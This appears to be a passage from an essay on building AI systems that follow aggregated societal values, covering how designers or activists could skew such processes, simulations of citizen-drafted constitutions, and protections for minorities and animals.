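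Manipulation is a more serious difficulty. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) looks for ways to rig a system that follows society's values. Its designers could count only their allies' values, ask loaded questions or combine answers in a way that favours one side. They could also choose, from the ethically defensible designs, whichever gives the result they want. Baum compares this to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. Listing the electorates before seeing the results makes manipulation harder, but designers who already know roughly what each group thinks can still use that knowledge when choosing the list.

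Outsiders can change who takes part. Suppose activists are 5% of the public but ten times as likely as others to volunteer for a panel. They will make up about a third of the volunteers, and quotas for age and education won't correct this if activists come in all ages and levels of education. Inviting people at random helps because activists can't invite themselves, and paying participants may persuade more of the others to accept. Publishing the weights early could make the problem worse by showing activists which traits to claim, so a developer could release them only after collecting all the answers.

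Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which citizens propose changes to a constitution and a committee deliberates on them. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the committee had good intentions. This result is encouraging for open calls for suggestions, but the problem becomes how to select the committee. Real activists may also find tactics that the simulation lacked.

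In one of Baum's worst cases, a powerful AI system follows the values of everyone alive, so a hostile country could change those values by killing people who disagree with it. Past killing has already had this effect. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, would be a much larger share of humanity without genocide. An AI system that counts each living person once therefore gives the perpetrators' descendants extra influence. Counting Indigenous people more heavily might partly correct this, but a developer would have to justify weighting people unequally.

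Not all influence on people's values is bad. Teaching ethics also changes what people value, and Baum thinks it should continue. To distinguish teaching from intimidation, a designer needs a standard that does not come from adding up people's values, because the manipulation changes those values.

Minorities can lose out even when nobody cheats. A random panel of 145 has about a 23% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Quotas can guarantee the group a seat, but only if the developer has thought of that group, and a single member can still be outvoted every time. The candidate answers may also be so similar that none of them offers what the group wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much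 more than language models' responses do.

Anthropic's 2023 rule, which favoured principles with support across opinion groups, stops a majority from imposing its rules on a minority, but it also drops whatever only the minority wants. Beltoft and colleagues' minority texts would keep those demands on record. An auditor could then see whether the same group loses in every revision, though finding that pattern would not fix it.

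A developer can provide stronger protection by putting some matters beyond any vote. Beltoft and colleagues would treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. Baum suggests a hybrid in which the system mainly maximises total well-being and follows society's views where doing so would reduce well-being only slightly. Either limit would protect a small religious group from a hostile majority, but would have to come from somebody's moral judgment. Animals would benefit from a limit that required the system to count their suffering, but if the public had to approve it first, the 96% who see nothing wrong with eating meat might well vote it down.
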